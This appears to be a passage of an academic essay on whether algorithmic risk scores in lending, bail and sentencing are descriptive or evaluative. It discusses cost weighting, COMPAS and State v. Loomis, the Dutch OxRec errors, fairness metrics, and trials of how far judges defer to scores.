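Biddle (2020) draws on this tradition in *On Predicting Recidivism* to argue that machine-learning systems are value-laden in ways similar to human decisions, since designing them involves trade-offs. That seems right, but it doesn't make "14% of similar borrowers default" an evaluative output. The bank can check the number against later defaults, whereas toxicologists can't deliberately dose people with dioxin to check the results of rat studies. If the bank coded too many doubtful files as defaults, fewer borrowers will default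 under a stricter definition than the model predicted, and the bank can correct it, though not for the people it refused.

### When costs get into the number

Developers sometimes build the costs of errors into the predicted probability on purpose. Defaults are uncommon, so a model can keep its errors small by predicting that almost everyone will repay. Developers often correct for this by counting each default more than once in training.

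Take 100 borrowers with similar files, of whom 20 defaulted and 80 repaid. If the developer counts each default four times, the algorithm sees the equivalent of 80 defaults and 80 repayments, and a model that fits these data closely will report a 50% chance of default where the true figure is 20%. In general, counting defaults w times turns a true probability p into

w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p)

On the scorecard, the borrower falls by 40 points, from 527 to 487.

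The weight of four represents a ratio of costs. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains from a repaid loan should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 20%. With the weighted model, it can make exactly the same decisions by refusing anyone who scores above 50%, because the cost ratio is now built into the score instead of the cut-off. But the score is false as a description of the chance of default, since 20 in 100 people who score 50% default, not 50.

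A weighted score causes harm when someone reads it as the actual chance of default. A loan officer who reads "50%" will think the applicant is as likely to default as to repay. If a second department then applies the 20% limit to the weighted scores, the bank counts the cost of default twice and refuses everyone whose true chance of default is above about 6%. Dividing the weighted odds of default by four reverses the weighting, but staff can do this only if someone has recorded the weight.

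Elkan proved a theorem about how to change the mix of training examples so that an ordinary learning method produces decisions that reflect costs. But *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* also argues that changing the mix has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce, so the jump from 20% to 50% will not occur with every technique. It recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. This keeps probabilities separate from costs, as Jeffrey wanted, but for engineering reasons.

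Standard tools now make the division easy to follow. The documentation for scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, includes an example with German credit records. The programmer enters a fixed gain or cost for each of the four possible results, and the software tunes the cut-off accordingly. The software will accept any figures, and the programmer may well not know what a default costs the bank, let alone the borrower.

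### Equally accurate models

Even with careful records and no weighting, the data may not determine a single probability for each person. Two models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity.

Suppose one model estimates the risk of default partly from how long people have lived at their address, and another partly from how often they have recently applied for credit. For a woman who has just moved house and has never borrowed, the first model gives a risk of 14% and the second 8%. Both figures can be right, because 14% of the people who resemble her on the factors the first model uses default, and 8% of those who resemble her on the factors the second uses do. If the bank lends only when the estimated risk is below 10%, its choice of model determines whether she gets the loan.

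Two equally accurate models can disagree about many applicants. Suppose each model refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 150 people are refused by both. Each model then refuses 50 people whom the other accepts. If six people in each group of 50 would have defaulted, the two models make the same number of mistakes, but the decision for 100 applicants, one in ten, depends on which model the bank uses.

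The bank could combine the models, and should if that improves the predictions. But there will usually be several combined models that do about equally well, sometimes differing only in the random numbers used to start the training, and the bank can't choose between them on accuracy. It could average them, or send people to a loan officer when the models disagree. Or it could choose the model that refuses fewer people who have recently moved, on the ground that moving for work shouldn't count against anyone. That would be a value judgement, and probably a better way to choose than leaving it to chance.

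The 14% still has some use, but it is odd to treat "her" probability of default as a fact about her, like her height. Another equally good model would have produced a different number, and a borrower who sees only one has no way of knowing that.

### Charging more instead of refusing

Many lenders avoid a single cut-off by charging riskier borrowers more, which they call risk-based pricing. The lender's rule works in reverse here. Instead of starting with the gain and finding the highest acceptable probability, the lender starts with the probability and finds the gain at which it breaks even:

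g = p × L ÷ (1 − p)

If L is £4,000 and the lender is to break even, a borrower who repays has to bring in about £211 over the cost of making the loan when the chance of default is 5%, and about £651 when it is 14%. Among 100 borrowers with a 14% chance of default, the 86 who repay contribute about £56,000, which covers the £4,000 lost on each of the other 14. Borrowers who repay cover the losses on those who default with or without risk-based pricing, which only changes which of them pay.

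A lender could instead charge everyone the same. If half its customers have a 5% chance of default and half have a 14% chance, a flat charge of about £420 would cover its losses. The safer half would pay about £209 more than under risk-based pricing, and the riskier half about £231 less. In a competitive market, the safer half might leave for a lender that matches prices more closely to risk, so the flat charge may not last unless the law requires it. The probabilities of default don't determine whether a flat charge would be fairer.

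Pricing also makes prediction harder to separate from judgement, because the chance of default that the software estimates depends partly on what people decide to charge. A higher charge means higher instalments, and some borrowers will default because of them. If the chance of default is 14% at the original price and charging £651 raises it to 17%, the lender needs to charge about £819 to break even, and that may raise the chance again.

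The division still holds if the software predicts default separately at each price. A prediction of 17% at this price is as descriptive as the earlier 14%. But when a lender charges a borrower a high price because she is a poor risk, the price itself may make her more likely to default. A lender that sees only the final default rate will take it as proof that the price was right.

### The same file at the insurer's and the employer's

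Insurers, landlords and employers also use credit records, most extensively in the United States. A landlord who reads a score of 540 on a lender's scale learns that about 14% of similar people fall behind on loans. This is an imperfect guide to whether an applicant will pay the rent, because some people pay rent before anything else and miss credit card payments, while others do the reverse. The landlord also needs to know what an empty flat or a tenant in arrears would cost him, which no bank has measured.

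Many American car insurers use credit data to build separate scores that predict insurance claims. Employers generally see a report of debts and payments without a score, and few could say what outcome they are trying to predict from it. Suppose a firm is worried about theft, and one in 1,000 employees with good credit steals, compared with three in 1,000 with bad credit. If the firm refuses everyone with bad credit, it turns away 997 honest people for every three thieves it avoids. It might still do so if the thefts were large enough, but someone would have to weigh those losses against turning away the honest applicants.

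An employer can easily read a credit report as evidence of character, turning "missed four payments" into the thick term "irresponsible". A man who missed them while his wife was in hospital and a man who missed them because he gambled may have identical records. If both are equally likely to default on the next loan, a lender that wants only to predict default has no reason to tell them apart. But an employer who wants to know whether someone is responsible needs to know why he missed the payments.

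The sociologist Barbara Kiviat interviewed Americans who make hiring decisions and found that they often try to reconstruct the story behind the figures in a credit report, so that they can decide whether the applicant was to blame. This is evaluation by people, and it is not very reassuring, because the report gives them little to build the story from and an applicant who never hears the story can't correct it.

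Kiviat also studied how American policymakers debated the use of credit data in car insurance. Insurers argued that the scores predicted claims. Many policymakers wanted to know why, and objected to higher premiums for people whose credit had suffered because of illness, divorce or job loss. Several states require insurers to make exceptions for such misfortunes.

Those policymakers thought that some facts should not count against a person even when they help predict what she will do. They were not disputing a probability or asking insurers to put a different cost on a mistake. The lender's formula cannot express their objection, because g and L measure what happens after a decision, not the grounds for it. A bank can still act on the objection by leaving medical debts out of its model. Its predictions may become slightly less accurate, and an applicant who would have scored 14% might score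 9% and get her loan. Whoever ordered the change made a value judgement in her favour, but the loan officer cannot tell that from the score.

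## Risk bands, labels and recommendations in bail and sentencing

A lender can calculate a cut-off from what it earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. A judge deciding on bail has no such figures, because nobody has agreed how many weeks in jail for people who would have stayed out of trouble would be justified to prevent one assault. But risk scores often reach judges already sorted into "low", "medium" and "high", and whoever set the boundaries seems to have judged how much risk is too much.

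### How COMPAS arrives at "high"

In February 2013, someone fired a gun from a stolen car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. The car crashed, and police caught Eric Loomis, who had run from it. As Rubel and colleagues recount, he denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and operating the car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the three most serious charges but let the court treat the facts alleged in them as true when it sentenced him. The judge ordered a presentence report, which included scores from Northpointe's COMPAS.

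A COMPAS assessment begins with criminal records and an interview. The news organisation ProPublica published a version of the questionnaire in 2016, with 137 questions. Many are factual, such as how often the person has moved in the past year. Others ask for an opinion, such as whether the interviewer suspects the person of belonging to a gang, or whether the person thinks someone who is hungry has a right to steal. Only some of the answers count towards the reoffending scales, but Rubel and colleagues list "criminal associates" among the factors COMPAS uses, along with prior arrests, work, housing, drug use and age at first arrest.

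The software multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are a trade secret, and the raw score means little to anyone outside the company. The software therefore compares the raw score with those of a norm group, a sample of people assessed earlier, and reports a decile from 1 to 10. A decile of 8 means that the person scored higher than at least 70% of the norm group. The decile is still a description, and anyone with the norm group's scores could check it. Northpointe then labels deciles 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

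About 30% of the norm group will be labelled "high" whatever its members go on to do. If every member became half as likely to reoffend and their ranking stayed the same, their labels would not change. "High" therefore means only "higher than most of the norm group". A judge could easily take it to mean "likely to reoffend" or "too dangerous to release", but neither follows from a decile. Rubel and colleagues quote Northpointe's short guide to the bar charts in its reports: "big bars, bad—little bars, good". "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, so here the company is clearly evaluating rather than describing.

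ProPublica checked how often people with these labels were rearrested by comparing the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their records over the next two years. Of those with a medium or high score for general reoffending, 61% were arrested again. Of those with a medium or high score for violence, only about 20% were arrested for a new violent offence, a rate a judge could not have guessed from the label.

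### Where "high" begins

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, assigns its bands by probability instead of rank. The Dutch probation services introduced it in 2018 to help advise prosecutors and courts, and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), explains how the tool works.

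A probation officer enters thirteen characteristics, including age, sex, marital status, education, work, income, drug use and a score for the neighbourhood. Each one raises or lowers a total, which a formula turns into a percentage. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and drug abuse adds 0.4117. In the inspectorate's made-up example, a person has a 25% chance of reoffending within one year and 36% within two, and a 5% and 7% chance of committing a violent offence over the same periods. The software labels the person's general risk "medium" and risk of violence "low".

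The percentages are descriptive, but the label "medium" depends on two choices that have nothing to do with him. People chose to set the "medium" band at 30% to 50% and to apply the bands to the two-year figure. His one-year figure, 25%, would have put him in the "low" band.

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the probation services also use a tool called Static-99R, which has its own bands.

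| Tool and outcome | Where "high" begins |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | Top 30% of the norm group |
| OxRec, any new offence | 50% |
| OxRec, violent offence | 30% |
| Static-99R, sexual offence | 19.6% |

A 35% chance is therefore "medium" if the outcome is any new offence and "high" if it is a violent one. The cutoffs probably differ because violence is worse, so people worry about it at lower probabilities. If so, "high" is a thick term, because it combines how likely something is with how much it matters.

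A defender of the labels could answer that "high" is always relative to what is usual. A temperature of 39°C is high for a child and low for an oven, and saying so is not a value judgement. Perhaps a 20% chance of a sexual offence is "high" only because most men convicted of one have a lower chance. The label could then be purely descriptive, but only for readers who know what is usual. Dutch probation officers who use Static-99R see points and a band but no percentage, and the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid warns that they may misread the bands because these differ between tools. An officer who is used to OxRec might well think that "high" on Static-99R means a chance of at least 30%.

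OxRec prints the percentage next to the band, but court judgments often leave it out. The inspectorate found 97 published Dutch judgments that mention an OxRec estimate. They gave the risk band, and only a few also gave the probability. In the others, a 31% chance and a 49% chance would both appear only as "medium". A training podcast for probation officers suggests that an officer who thinks someone is a medium risk when OxRec gives "low" could check whether the percentage is only a point or two below the cutoff. That is sensible, but it also teaches officers to treat the cutoff as a real boundary between levels of risk.

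The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin argued in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017) that the developers of such tools make policy choices about sentencing when they define reoffending and divide people into categories, usually with little public scrutiny. Virginia made one such choice publicly in the 1990s. Its legislature asked the state's sentencing commission whether a quarter of the property and drug offenders bound for prison could safely receive other punishments, and the commission set the cut-off of its risk tool accordingly. Voters who disagreed with that proportion could tell who was responsible for it. But a quota has the same weakness as a decile, because it fixes how many people count as low risk before anyone knows how risky they are.

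### Points and a local matrix

The Public Safety Assessment separates the score from the recommendation more clearly. A foundation set up by Laura and John Arnold developed it for American bail decisions, and New Jersey adopted it across the state in 2017. It uses nine factors, all drawn from a defendant's age, current charge and record, so nobody has to interview him. It produces a score for missing court, a score for a new arrest and a flag for violence. The developers have published the points for all of them. These are the points for a new arrest:

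| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while he has another charge pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, has never served a sentence and missed one hearing last year. He gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. A published table converts the total of 7 to a 5 on the scale for new arrests, which runs from 1 to 6. He gets a 4 on the scale for missing court and no flag for violence. If he had been 23 when arrested, he would have had 5 points and a 4 for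 a new arrest.

Up to this point the tool describes the defendant, though in shorthand. To know what a score of 5 means, a judge has to find out what share of people with that score are rearrested in her county, because the score itself is not a probability.

The evaluation is in a separate document, a matrix that each place using the tool draws up for itself. The score for missing court runs along one side and the score for a new arrest along the other, and local officials decide which conditions of release belong in each cell. One county might release the young man with text-message reminders of his hearings, while the next might require weekly meetings and an ankle monitor. Officials in the two counties can agree on every fact and score and still recommend different treatment, and anyone who objects to the ankle monitor knows that the matrix is the document to change.

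A matrix is close to what Robbins wants, since he accepts software that applies rules people have written. However, the people who filled in its cells did not know this defendant's circumstances, and he gets the point for a missed hearing whether he overslept or was in hospital. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an absurd case of the same problem, in which an assessor filling in a form to decide whether someone qualified for a carer entered no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A judge can hear about the hospital and depart from the matrix, so the quality of the recommendation depends partly on whether she has time to ask.

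The points are harder to classify as written or learned, since statisticians derived them from past cases and then rounded them to whole numbers. The Dutch inspectorate had to draw a similar line to decide which tools fall under the EU's AI Act. It counted OxRec as an AI system because an algorithm had learned its weights from data, but not Static-99R, because people had devised its points. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the argument about OxRec convincing at first sight but have reservations, because people chose which factors OxRec would use and how it would combine them, and the algorithm settled only how much each one counts. They add that criminologists may call a method statistics when computer scientists would call much the same thing machine learning. For a judge, the origin of the weights probably matters less than whether she can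 see them, and the Public Safety Assessment is much better than COMPAS in that respect.

### Two ways to count the same errors

ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS was that its errors differed by race. ProPublica counted defendants as flagged if they had a medium or high score. The false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new arrest within two years who had been flagged, was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest in that period who had not been flagged, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for White defendants.

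Northpointe replied that ProPublica should have grouped defendants by their scores, not by whether they were later rearrested. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be rearrested, so she needs to know how often people with a high score are rearrested. This share, the positive predictive value (PPV), was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so a high score meant roughly the same for both groups.

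Both sides' figures were correct. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a new arrest, and when base rates differ that much, it is very hard to make both kinds of figure equal across the groups. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 50%, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 who will be rearrested. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not be rearrested, a false positive rate of 40%. In another group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 who will be rearrested and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 17%.

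The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova stated the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here b is the base rate and FNR is the false negative rate. The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for human judges as well as software. The Broward figures fit it, apart from rounding.

A court that wanted the same false positive rate in both imaginary groups could lower the 40% rate to 17% and keep the PPV at 60%, but the tool would then fail to flag 74% of the people in that group who will be rearrested. The court could not raise the other group's rate to 40% at that PPV, because even if the tool flagged all 300 people in that group who will be rearrested, it would wrongly flag only 200 of the 700 others, or 29%.

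Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for scores that are not divided into bands. They considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of rearrest in every group. The average score of people who will be rearrested should be the same across groups, and so should the average score of people who won't. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rearrest rate. The conflict therefore remains even when a tool reports probabilities without labels.

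A court cannot work out from the data alone which of these rates it should equalise. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has reason to care about the false positive rate, since it is his chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. His neighbours may care more about people who go on to offend without having been flagged. A judge will want a flag to mean the same for everyone, because otherwise she would have to adjust for race herself. These concerns are all reasonable, and ranking them means deciding which mistakes are worst.

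Northpointe's measure, PPV, has the advantage of describing something the judge can use. The false positive rate, by contrast, can fall without making anyone the tool had flagged better off. If police arrest another 500 people in the first imaginary group for trivial offences, and the tool flags none of them and none is arrested again, the group's false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%. But equal PPVs are a weak guarantee of fairness too. A group with a high base rate can still receive most of the wrongful flags, and because the base rate counts rearrests, heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can raise it. Neither Northpointe's figures nor ProPublica's could rule that out.

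### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Loomis had high scores on all three COMPAS risk scales. The trial judge told him that the assessment had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score whose workings Northpointe kept secret, that a sentence should rest on his own conduct and not on data about a group, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

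In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal but restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may consider them when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. They may not use the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. The scores may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own.

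The court also required any presentence report with COMPAS scores to include written warnings. The report must tell the judge that Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors, and that the scores are based on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. It must also say that some studies raise the question of whether the scores overstate minority offenders' risk, that nobody had checked the national norm group against Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

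The warning about group data addresses a complaint many defendants would share. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the hypothetical example of a man whom a system rates as a high risk for missing court because of how similar people behaved, although he intends to turn up. His complaint is understandable, but a judge who doubts him because of her experience with other defendants is also using group data, though he can talk to her and not to the system.

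None of this confines the score to description. The court regulated how judges use the label, but the report may still print "high", and the warnings do not include the rearrest rate for people with that label, the fact that would help a judge most. The court's distinction between decisions about supervision and decisions about prison is also hard to apply. If a judge decides that someone cannot live safely in the community, she will normally send him to prison, so a score that she may weigh when considering supervision can also affect whether he is imprisoned. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a court may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it. Even a conscientious judge probably could not tell which of the two she had done. In Loomis's own case the trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

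### Risk and blame

Forecasts are better suited to bail than to sentencing. A defendant awaiting trial is presumed innocent, so the judge is not supposed to punish him. She mainly has to ask whether he will come back to court and whether he will hurt anyone in the meantime, and a good forecast gives her much of the answer.

A judge who is given a risk score still has to decide what chance of a new crime justifies locking up someone who may be innocent. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argued in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that a criminal charge does not in itself make it more acceptable to detain someone as dangerous. If the state may not detain an uncharged man who has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, it needs some further reason to detain a defendant with the same chance. Few people would accept detaining the uncharged man. Mayson's argument therefore suggests that many courts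 set their cut-offs for defendants too low, which a risk score cannot disprove.

At sentencing the judge also has to weigh blame, which depends on what someone did and why. Suppose two men rob a shop together and play equal parts in it. One is 20, single and out of work, with a 55% chance of reoffending. The other is 45, married and employed, with a 20% chance. Blame alone would justify equal sentences, or a slightly shorter one for the younger man because of his age, whereas risk alone would justify a longer one for him. OxRec's factors include years of schooling, income and marital status, even though being unmarried doesn't make anyone deserve a longer sentence.

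Risk and blame diverge most sharply over age. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated in 2018 that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Courts commonly treat youth as a reason for leniency, since young people are less mature and more impulsive. A judge might shorten a sentence because the offender is 19, then lengthen it again because he is labelled "high risk", without realising that the label mostly reflects his age. This could happen even if every number behind the label were accurate. She could avoid the mistake if the report showed how much each factor had contributed, but the secrecy that the Wisconsin court accepted makes that impossible.

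The criminologist Norval Morris thought that blame sets upper and lower limits on a fair sentence, and that other considerations, including risk, may settle where it falls between them. If the robbery deserves between three and five years, the older man might get three and the younger man five. Supporters say that nobody is punished more than he deserves, and that the low-risk man receives some mercy. The younger man could reply that he is serving two extra years for crimes he has not committed. Whether he is right depends on how wide the range of deserved sentences is. If it is narrow, a forecast can change the sentence only a little. Wisconsin's permission to divert low-risk offenders fits Morris's scheme fairly well, and it seems easier to defend than adding years for high risk. But anyone left in prison because his score was too high for diversion may not see much difference.

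### A percentage that nobody checked

Robbins prefers descriptive outputs partly because people can test them, but for more than seven years nobody properly tested OxRec's percentages in the Dutch probation services' software. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that since 2018 this software had swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, which lowered the estimates for detainees and raised them for others. It had weighted drug problems at 0.512 instead of 0.571 when estimating general reoffending. It had also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, because the Dutch data used to check the tool had no information about such illness, so people with psychosis got estimates that were too low.

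To see how much this mattered, the inspectorate calculated the intended and actual results for all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. For general reoffending, 14.4% of the combinations ended up in too low a band and 6.7% in too high a band. For violent reoffending, the figures were 4.2% and 1.7%. The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it is among real people, so it does not support a claim about real recommendations. For example, people with a severe mental illness would presumably make up half of the combinations, but they are surely a much smaller share of those whom probation officers assess. The Dutch newspaper Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) nevertheless reported that the risk could have been wrong in about a quarter of the probation services' recommendations. The inspectorate did not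 investigate how many actual recommendations or sentences the errors changed.

Mistakes of this kind are not limited to machine learning. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that programmers who turn a policy into code may make errors, or may settle unclear points themselves and so make policy without authority. The second problem also seems to have occurred here. Researchers had trained OxRec on data from 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and counted people as employed only if they had paid work. Dutch officers also counted volunteers and people looking after children. Counting childcare as work may be admirable, but OxRec's weight for employment came from data that counted only paid work. Eleven of the thirteen factors had different definitions in the two countries.

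Before the tool's introduction, its developers compared its estimates with Dutch records and found that it greatly overestimated reoffending. They scaled everyone's estimate down but did not retrain the model. The tool was also worse at ranking people by risk in the Netherlands than in Sweden. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it scored the reoffender higher 68% of the time in the Netherlands and 75% of the time in Sweden. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

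Another of the changes came from a value judgement. The original model used migrant background, which the probation services left out because the Dutch constitution forbids such discrimination. The software then gave everybody 30.75% of the weight for migrant background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The inspectorate objects that this distorts each individual's estimate, and that the model should have been retrained without the factor. The decision not to count people's origins was a good value judgement, but carrying it out badly made the estimates less accurate as descriptions.

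Income and the neighbourhood score stayed in the tool, although the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. In 2020 the responsible minister told critics that the neighbourhood score selects people by social and economic status, not by ethnicity. The probation services said that the score changed the estimate by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid treated this small effect as an argument against using the score. Such a factor is permissible only if, among other conditions, it substantially improves the tool, and one that changes the estimate so little probably does not.

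The three Dutch probation organisations paused their use of OxRec in response to the inspectorate's report, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*. They are also examining whether parts of the tool discriminate, according to a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

Probation officers had always been free to disagree with OxRec if they gave reasons. In 2023 and 2024 their final assessments matched its result in 78% of cases. The inspectorate could not establish how often they would have reached the same assessment without it.

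## Whether people still do the evaluating when they are given a score

The 78% match between OxRec and Dutch probation officers' final assessments could mean that the officers deferred to the software, or that they made their own judgements and agreed with it. The difference matters for Robbins's rule, because limiting machines to description leaves people in control only if the people who read the description do the evaluating themselves.

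Giving a judge a score and leaving the evaluation to her can fail in several ways. She may assume that the software knows better than she does and defer to it, which psychologists call automation bias. She may form her own view but start from the score, and so end up closer to it than she otherwise would, which is anchoring. With forty hearings in a morning, she may have no time to form a view at all. She may disagree with the score and follow it anyway, because people will blame her if she overrides it and somebody gets hurt. Or she may do the evaluating herself but mention the score only when it supports what she had already decided, so that nobody else can tell the judgement was hers.

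### Agreement with advice that nobody saw

To measure deference, researchers need to know what the same people would have decided without the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, made this possible with a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, calls it the first field trial of its kind. At a first hearing in the county, a judicial officer called a commissioner either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or sets cash bail. The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and the recommendation from the county's matrix in a random half of the hearings, and neither in the other half.

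Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of its cases. They knew what the tool recommended in every case, including those where nobody in the courtroom did. Their counts give these shares:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
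| Cash bail set where the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond given where the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail set, all cases | 25% | 26% |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation three times in four when they saw it, only 5.6 percentage points more often than when they did not. With a sample of this size, the true effect of showing it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points. We can't tell from the trial whether the commissioners who changed their minds were deferring or had learned something useful. But they agreed so often without seeing the recommendation that the trial suggests OxRec's 78% is weak evidence of deference.

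*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers all the cases. Its summary reports larger effects for some defendants. The imaginary 22-year-old shoplifter who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest would have been in this group. Real defendants with that score got a signature bond in 58% of hearings where the commissioner did not see the assessment and 45% where they did. Most of the defendants who did not get a signature bond had to pay no more than $500.

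None of this had a measurable effect on outcomes. In hearings with the assessment, 28% of defendants went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in hearings without it. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may have predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. They also estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the kind of bail they got, so the choice of bail may have had little effect. If so, even a perfect score could hardly have improved outcomes. The trial is therefore better evidence about whether officials follow scores than about whether they should follow them.

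An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found hints that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores. The data were preliminary, but a score that does not use sex can still affect men and women differently if the person reading it takes sex into account.

### What a recommendation added in Kentucky

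Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the assessment, and they began to receive recommendations against money bail for lower-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), compared more than a million cases from before and after the change. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson told it that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

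Fewer additional people were released than the 13 points suggest. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 points. Many of the people whom judges now released without bail would presumably have paid bail and gone home anyway. A comparison of years before and after a law cannot rule out every other cause, but these judges do not seem to have followed the recommendations automatically.

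The economist Alex Albright used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Kentucky's judges already had the risk scores, so the recommendation gave them no new information about a defendant. It applied only to people below a cut-off, so Albright could use people above it to measure how bail was changing for other reasons. Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 50%, which suggests that recommendations do not work only by improving predictions.

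Albright attributes this to blame. A judge who releases someone without bail may end up in the newspapers if that person is rearrested, but she is blamed less if she was following official advice. Suppose she counts a release that ends in rearrest as nine times as bad as setting bail unnecessarily. By the lender's formula, she will set bail for anyone with more than a 10% chance of rearrest. If the recommendation lets her share the blame, so that she counts the release as only four times as bad, her limit rises to 20%, just as the public guarantee raised the bank's limit. A defendant with a 14% chance of rearrest now goes home without bail, although the judge's estimate of his risk is the same.

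This supports Robbins in one respect, since an evaluative output changed decisions even though judges already had the descriptive one. But the recommendation could do this without judges believing that the machine knew better, because it protected them from criticism. Without it, fear of criticism would have led judges to set money bail for more people, and that kind of human control is not worth preserving. The effect was also uneven, since judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same score.

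Fear of blame can also work against the defendant, and a purely descriptive score is enough to cause it. If a judge releases a man with "40% chance of rearrest" in his file and he is rearrested, the score can be used as evidence against her. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, expect that people who depart from an algorithm will attract suspicion and have to justify themselves at length, while those who follow it will not.

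### Judges who disagreed on purpose

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used Virginia's tool for diverting low-risk offenders from prison. Judges gave longer sentences to offenders with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, so they plainly used the tool. But it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce the number of people in prison. Stevenson and Doleac also noted, in the 2019 version of the paper, that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

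The judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. They were more lenient than the tool recommended with young offenders, whose age raises their scores. The judges may have thought that youth reduced the blame. If so, they weighed the forecast against something it left out, as Robbins wants people to do. A researcher who measures only reoffending will still record this leniency as a mistake.

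Race also predicted departures from the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Black offenders got longer sentences than that advice would suggest, which may reflect bias. The same discretion allowed both leniency toward young offenders and harsher treatment of Black offenders, and it is difficult to design a rule that keeps only the leniency. Simulations suggest that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature had asked for.

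Results from other places are more favourable but less reliable. A 2019 analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of risk assessment tools and found that using these tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37% and of reoffending by 15%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Dane County trial, which was much better designed, found no such benefits.

### Scores as justification

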